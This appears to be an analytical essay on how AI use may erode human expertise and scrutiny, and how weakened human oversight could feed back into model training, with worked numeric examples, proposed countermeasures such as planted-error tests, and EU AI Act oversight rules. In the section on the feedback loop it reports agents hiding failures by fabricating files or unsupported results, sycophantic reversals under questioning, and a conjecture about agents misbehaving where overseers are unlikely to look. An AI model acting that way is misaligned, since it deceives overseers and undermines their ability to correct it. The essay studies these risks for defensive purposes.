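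Growth can therefore slow even if junior employment doesn't fall, because fewer novices learn from the best experts. Automation can also speed up growth if it lets those experts run more projects. If A could supervise three projects with two novices each, and B kept the other two novices, the average would rise to 9. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first effect better than the second, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on where the affected juniors go.

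In Ide's model, skill declines because of a change in who works with whom. The model assumes that novices learn by working with experts, so it isn't evidence that they do. The basic version also assumes that all of a novice's tasks give equally good access to the expert's knowledge, so a novice loses nothing if a machine takes her dullest task, provided she keeps the same mentor.

### When people stop learning

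Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study what people learn by working things out for themselves, leaving out firms and mentors. A good decision takes general knowledge, such as liability law, and knowledge of the particular case, such as what the supplier sells. A person who makes the effort to learn gains both. She benefits from understanding her own case, and others can later use what she adds to general knowledge. When AI advises her on the case, she makes less effort and adds less to general knowledge.

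Let X measure how precise the community's general knowledge is, C what everyone's effort adds to it in a period, and D how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. In this notation, general knowledge in the next period is

1 / (1/(X + C) + D)

If D is 0.1 and C is 2.67, general knowledge stays at 4. If AI advice permanently halves the contribution from effort, general knowledge settles at about 3. But effort would then fall further, because understanding a case is less useful to someone with less general knowledge to apply to it.

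Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards for effort. If a 1% cut in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, sufficiently accurate AI drives general knowledge to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. In both cases, making AI advice more accurate beyond some point leaves people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive, so collapse should be less likely in medicine than in fields without them.

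Acemoglu and colleagues derive collapse from strong assumptions. Case knowledge has no value without general knowledge, and in the basic version AI adds nothing to general knowledge. The second assumption is hard to accept for mathematics after the manuscripts of October 2026. When they let AI generate some general knowledge, a collapse no longer destroys all of it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations in the model are identical groups that replace one another without overlapping. The model therefore has no older experts to pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the main results.

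In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and slow feedback limit how far the cost to verify can fall. AI can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

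Suppose a model drafts a liability clause for a cent, a lawyer charges $50 to check it, and the clause is worth $40 to the customer. The customer won't pay for the check but may well use the clause anyway. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for cases like this, where the work is cheap but checking it is unaffordable.

They also argue that fewer people will be able to check AI output. In what they call the Missing Junior Loop, people build expertise through routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can later verify what AI produces. In the Codifier's Curse, experts turn what they know into data that trains their replacements. The lawyers who sell their judgments to AI developers already do this. An individual lawyer has little reason to refuse, since a developer can buy similar judgments from someone else.

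Like Ide, Catalini and colleagues assume the link between junior work and expertise. They also assume that automation gets cheaper faster than checking does, and much of their conclusion follows directly from these two assumptions. The second is open to question, because AI critic models and searches can also make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues accept that investing in verification could prevent the bad outcome, but they warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots.

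The loss of experts would be slow in any case. Suppose 1,000 lawyers can check liability clauses, 5% of them retire each year, and 50 newly trained lawyers replace them. If the number of newcomers fell by 19%, the size of the gap in the payroll data, there would be about 924 lawyers after ten years, and the total would eventually level off at 810. If no newcomers learned the skill, about 600 would remain after ten years. Rebuilding the supply would also be slow, since each replacement takes years to train.

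### How the supply could recover

A shortage of experts should raise their pay and attract more people to the work. Some lawyers already earn hundreds of dollars an hour from AI developers. But the higher pay comes after training, and trainees can't borrow against it in the models of Garicano and Rayo and of Ide. In the ten-firm example, doubling a trained lawyer's salary would not help a junior whom nobody will train.

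This obstacle is probably smaller than it is in the models, because students already borrow to pay for university. Kim mentions other ways to finance training, including government loans and agreements to work for lower pay for some years afterwards. A firm in the example could recover its $300,000 if the trained lawyer accepted $30,000 a year less than the market rate for ten years. Luis Rayo would rather universities taught broadly useful principles, so that graduates start work above the level of AI. That would help students learn the negligence rule, which a lecturer can state in a sentence, but it would help less with the habit of looking for what a contract leaves out.

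Simulated practice could let novices train without working for paying clients. A program could give a law student a thousand contracts with planted defects and correct her after each one, which is quicker than waiting for a senior colleague. Catalini and colleagues expect such practice to shorten the time needed to master a skill. But experts would have to supply or check the defects, and the student would practise only on the kinds of mistake they had thought of. Rousse and Scapini propose a compromise in which novices use AI with guidance from human mentors, so that it helps them build judgment from experience instead of bypassing that experience. They describe this proposal as exploratory.

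AI may also help juniors catch up in ordinary work. Garicano lists several studies in which the least experienced gained most. In field experiments with 4,867 software developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers benefited more than others. But these studies measure what people produce with AI, and the experiments on learning with AI show that people can do well with a tool and still lack the skill to work without it. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the sooner a trainee is fully skilled, the less the senior earns from her, so faster learning may make a firm less willing to take her on unless AI also raises what she can eventually do.

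Perhaps the strongest reply is that AI developers don't need a whole profession. If they need 2,000 excellent lawyers, they could still find enough after a decline from 1,000,000 lawyers to 800,000. They could even pay for the training. At $300,000 each, training 2,000 juniors would cost $600 million, which is what Mercor alone would pay its contractors in 150 days at its August rate. A developer would also have less reason than a law firm to worry about a trained lawyer leaving, because it would keep the judgments she had already given.

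That calculation assumes developers can identify future experts before training them. Professions usually train many people and discover over the years which of them have exceptional judgment. If a profession trains fewer juniors, or its best experts take on fewer of them, it may also produce fewer exceptional experts. Developers would also need experts in many narrow specialities, where even a large profession may have only a few dozen people who can find the remaining errors.

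## Whether declining skill could feed back into training, and what would prevent it

A smaller supply of experts would slow the improvement of AI systems but would not by itself make them worse. The systems could get worse if developers trained models on the judgments of people whose scrutiny was weakening, and those models then weakened it further. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reports no new measurements, warns of such a feedback loop.

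### The proposed loop

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about AI agents, which carry out long tasks and sometimes stop to ask for permission, for example to delete a file. The user has to follow the agent's plan, judge whether each step is safe and get her own work done, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. After enough requests, she may approve them without paying close attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue.

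1. Prolonged use of AI weakens people's scrutiny, because they tire, trust the system too much or lose skill.
2. They approve output more easily, for example because an explanation reads fluently.
3. The developer treats their approvals as evidence of success.
4. Training moves the model towards output that people approve easily, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
5. That output gives people less to question, so their scrutiny weakens further.

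Developers want correct and well-scrutinised work but measure approval. Whenever the two diverge, the loop can start without any developer intending it. The evidence is much better for some links in it than for others.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI weakens scrutiny | Measured on single occasions; lasting loss inferred | Automation bias experiments; the Polish colonoscopy study |
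| Weaker scrutiny makes approval easier | Inferred | Reviewers at one software company commented on a smaller share of changes as their load doubled |
| Developers treat approval as success | Measured in some products | Cursor's rewards for accepted suggestions; ChatGPT's thumbs ratings |
| Training favours what people approve easily | Measured, but not with people whose scrutiny had declined | The sycophantic GPT-4o update; Composer's avoidance of difficult edits |
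| The new output weakens scrutiny further | Conjectured | No direct evidence |

Nobody has observed the whole loop, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". For the last link, they cite research in which users preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. In another study, people gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. These findings show that people can like output that makes them less independent, but not that anyone's scrutiny declined over months of using such a model.

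Training might also make questions less useful to the people who still ask them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models learn to treat a person's question as a sign that the model's first answer was wrong. If a lawyer asks whether a liability clause really needs its negligence exception, the model might apologise and delete the exception. The study infers this explanation from the models' behaviour because it could not examine their internal workings.

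In tests, agents have hidden failures by reporting unsupported results or fabricating files. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could misbehave only where it predicted its overseer was unlikely to look, though this is also conjecture.

A similar loop could occur without any model training. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that as AI output looks more authoritative, the people checking it relax, managers see work flowing smoothly and raise quotas, and each check gets less time. The paper does not measure this effect. If the argument is right, stopping training on approvals would protect a developer's models but not the people who rely on them.

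### A worked decline

A slow loss of skill could have a sudden effect on training. In the earlier example of fluent wrong answers, training favours the correct answer only while evaluators notice more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the errors. Suppose they notice 60% at first and this share falls by a tenth of its value each year, so that after n years it is 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ. The table applies the earlier assumptions to a model that the developer trains from scratch each year.

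| Year | Detection rate | Correct answer wins | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 39% | 58% | 95% |
| 6 | 32% | 52% | 72% |
| 7 | 29% | 50% | 51% |
| 8 | 26% | 48% | 32% |
| 10 | 21% | 45% | 10% |

The detection rate drops below the threshold in year 8. In the first four years, evaluators lose a third of their ability to notice these errors, but the model still gets 95% of the answers right, so a developer who watched only its accuracy would have little warning.

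This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured a yearly rate of decline, and evaluators who practise checking could improve instead.

The decline in the table also doesn't depend on what the model does, so it isn't yet a loop. It would become one if training made wrong answers more persuasive as well. In the example, evaluators who miss an error still pick the correct answer 30% of the time. If that share falls by 2 percentage points a year, it reaches 20% after five years, which raises the threshold to 37.5%. The detection rate has fallen to 35% by then, so training starts to favour the wrong answer in year 5 instead of year 8.

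An AI checker could make up for much of the lost skill. Suppose evaluators notice only 20% of errors and a checker catches 50%. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time, so together they catch 60%. If the checker already catches everything the evaluators catch, the total stays at 50%. Both totals are well above the threshold.

However, a high overall detection rate can hide a kind of error that is rarely caught. Suppose half of a model's errors are missing exceptions and half are references to repealed statutes. The checker catches every missing exception but no repealed statute, because it learned the same out-of-date law as the model. If evaluators notice 20% of each kind, they and the checker together again catch 60% of all errors. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to include the exceptions. But only 20% of the references to repealed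 statutes would be caught, and the model would end up citing the law in force only 8% of the time. Since capable models tend to share mistakes, a developer needs to know the detection rate for each kind of error.

### When the loop would harm training

The loop makes models worse only if three conditions hold together.

- Developers train on the judgments of the people whose scrutiny is declining.
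- No independent ground truth corrects those judgments.
- Substitutes, such as automatic tests and better AI judges, arrive too late.

Laboratories have some control over the first condition because they choose whom they hire. OpenAI, for example, screened workers for InstructGPT and GDPval. A laboratory can also keep testing people after hiring them, as long as somebody can supply questions with known answers. If every lawyer's detection rate fell by a tenth each year, hiring only those who start at 90% would just delay the crossing from year 8 to year 11. But if some lawyers keep their skill, perhaps because they still do much of their work without AI, a laboratory can keep hiring them.

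Developers have much less control over ordinary users. Cursor trains its models on the reactions of whoever uses its editor, and all of these people program with AI. The loop is therefore most plausible in products that train on users' approvals. Even there, a developer can check what happens after a user approves an edit, as Cursor does when it measures how much of a model's edit remains in the code.

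The second condition fails where tests or proofs can expose a bad judgment. Elsewhere, a developer might check a reward model against judgments kept out of training, but this won't reveal bad judgments if the same people made both sets. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about evaluators under sustained strain, and hypothesizes that strain changes which answers they prefer. If so, a reward model would learn those preferences and then score well on a test that also contains them. AI judges would not necessarily solve the problem, because a judge whose own answers show the same bias can pass it on through its verdicts.

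The same can happen when a company uses AI to screen product ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes how review panels develop unspoken criteria for what looks promising, and how a model trained on their past decisions applies those biases on a larger scale. This can happen even if nobody's skill declines, but a decline would give the model worse decisions to copy.

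The third condition already looks doubtful in mathematics and programming, where much of the training signal comes from verifiable rewards. It is more plausible in law, where no automatic test would catch a missing exception. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the shift towards AI feedback further weakens human correction. But that shift also removes tired people's approvals from training, so it could break the feedback loop if the AI judges are good enough.

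### Objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep track of its plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. As evidence of the problem, they cite users' accounts of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

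Neither kind of evidence measures whether people catch errors. In Google DeepMind's experiments, people who judged without help became more accurate with practice. So people seem likely to adapt somewhat, at least if they still have to make their own judgments.

Others think better tools, such as clearer explanations and activity logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools. But they object that explanations can increase unwarranted trust, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session of approvals. The DeepMind results support both sides, because quotations without a verdict helped people, but the AI checker's reasoning misled them when it was wrong.

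A more ambitious objection is that preference training will produce models so well aligned that they won't need vigilant overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take. They add that preference training can't correct the feedback loop if people prefer the output that weakens their scrutiny. They would accept preference training as part of a system of oversight only if developers checked people's approvals against independent measures of how well those people were overseeing. This reply doesn't apply to training on tests and proofs, which doesn't need people's approval.

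### Keeping people able to check

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 countermeasures and recommend combining them, so that one can work where another fails. Most come from older research on automation, and few have evidence from people who evaluate language models.

The most direct protection against lost skill is regular work without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, compares this to pilots practising without the autopilot and recommends that institutions require it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest building it into the software that divides work between people and AI agents. The software would occasionally give people a task that it would otherwise have given to an agent, even if this was slightly less efficient.

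Neither work reports a trial. The study of Boeing 747 pilots suggests that people need to practise noticing problems even more than routine manual skills. A lawyer would therefore need to look for defects in contracts that no model has checked, as well as draft clauses herself.

Breaks and shifts help with tiredness more than with declining skill. Rotation can help with both if people alternate between doing the same task with and without assistance. Mitchell and colleagues support rotation by citing a 1996 study of people who monitored automated systems, long before language models existed.

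Tomašev and colleagues also want the software to help train juniors. It would track what each junior can do and give her tasks slightly beyond that. At first an agent might work alongside her or supply a template, and it would withdraw this help as she improved. A junior lawyer could start by completing a checklist for liability clauses and later review whole contracts alone.

The Turkish mathematics experiment gives the proposal some indirect support, because a chatbot that gave hints did much less harm to learning than one that gave answers. The main obstacle is again who pays for the junior's training.

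### Making approval harder to give carelessly

A person can also record her own verdict before she sees the model's. This keeps her from anchoring on the model's answer and leaves a record that others can audit. The COVID-19 study suggests that this isn't enough to protect her final verdict, because people often abandoned correct verdicts after getting wrong advice from an AI. A developer could still benefit by training on the first verdict instead of the final one.

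Tomašev and colleagues would have experts explain their judgments in detail or describe in advance how a plan might fail. They warn against demanding this too often, because people who face constant requests for verification stop taking them seriously. They would instead let routine, low-risk work through and ask for a justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This requires a system that can detect its own uncertainty, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that current models tend to be overconfident.

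People may not welcome such friction. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users like systems less when the design reduces overreliance. A company that trains or designs its product for user satisfaction would then have a reason to remove the safeguard.

The approver's incentives also matter. Mitchell and colleagues would not let anyone who gains from approval act as overseer, and would drop productivity targets that reward speed over scrutiny. This is the most direct answer to the loop of rising quotas, but the company would lose some of the output it bought the AI to produce.

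### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

An employer can measure a reviewer's detection rate directly by planting known errors in a model's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. The employer then removes the rest before anyone uses the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer.

They also propose watching for signs such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate, or fewer disagreements with the agent. These signs could come from worse reviewing, but they could also come from a better model, since people should disagree with it less. An employer can tell the two apart by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

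The test takes a fair amount of work. A lawyer who notices 40% of errors would usually score between 29% and 51% on 75 planted ones, a range just narrow enough to place her above the threshold in the worked example. If one output in 20 contained a planted error, she would have to review 1,500 outputs to see all 75. Training depends mainly on the group's average, so ten evaluators could share the task and review 150 outputs each.

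Planted errors have other drawbacks. Reviewers may learn to look for the kind of mistake their employer usually plants and miss others. The tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could later use the results to judge people's performance. And somebody has to write realistic errors, so the method needs at least a few people who still know what the model is likely to get wrong.

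### Checking approvals against outcomes

A developer who checks what happened after each approval can avoid counting careless approvals as successes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a high approval rate is not evidence of good oversight. They distinguish a radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report from staff who examine many results together and can have the system retrained. In their radiology example, a senior colleague also audits diagnoses. Such an audit would help a developer most if the senior colleague worked without seeing the AI's verdict.

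For product ideas, De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on how products did after launch instead of on the panel's decisions. This removes some of the panel's influence, but an idea the panel rejected never reaches the market, so it has no outcome to learn from. A company would have to launch a few rejected ideas to find out whether the panel was wrong about them.

Outcomes are even scarcer for liability clauses, so a developer would need experienced lawyers to recheck a random sample of approved clauses. If the lawyers found approvals were rising but the share of sound clauses was not, the developer could stop using those approvals before the next round of training.

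The last step in the loop needs a different check. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. This tracking could reveal a model that had adapted to weak oversight. The idea is new, and they report no test of it.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This category includes systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

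Article 14 mentions overseers' competence only in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under that rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act places a broader duty on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Neither article specifies how to test that competence or requires people to maintain it by working without AI.

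*The oversight paradox* criticises the Act for assuming that human competence stays stable as machines improve, and calls for overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system. The criticism fits Article 14 better than Article 26, because a deployer that kept an overseer whose competence had faded would arguably breach Article 26. A regulator would still need some way to detect this.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in the listed high-risk fields, until an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 26 apply to those systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

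The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened the more general duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For some products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU law gives equal or better protection, but it can't use this power to limit Article 26.

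The oversight rules cover people who supervise a system in use, not evaluators who grade its output for a developer. A tool that drafts contracts for businesses probably isn't a high-risk system, so the rules wouldn't apply to it. The rules could therefore improve training only if a developer later trains on an overseer's corrections.
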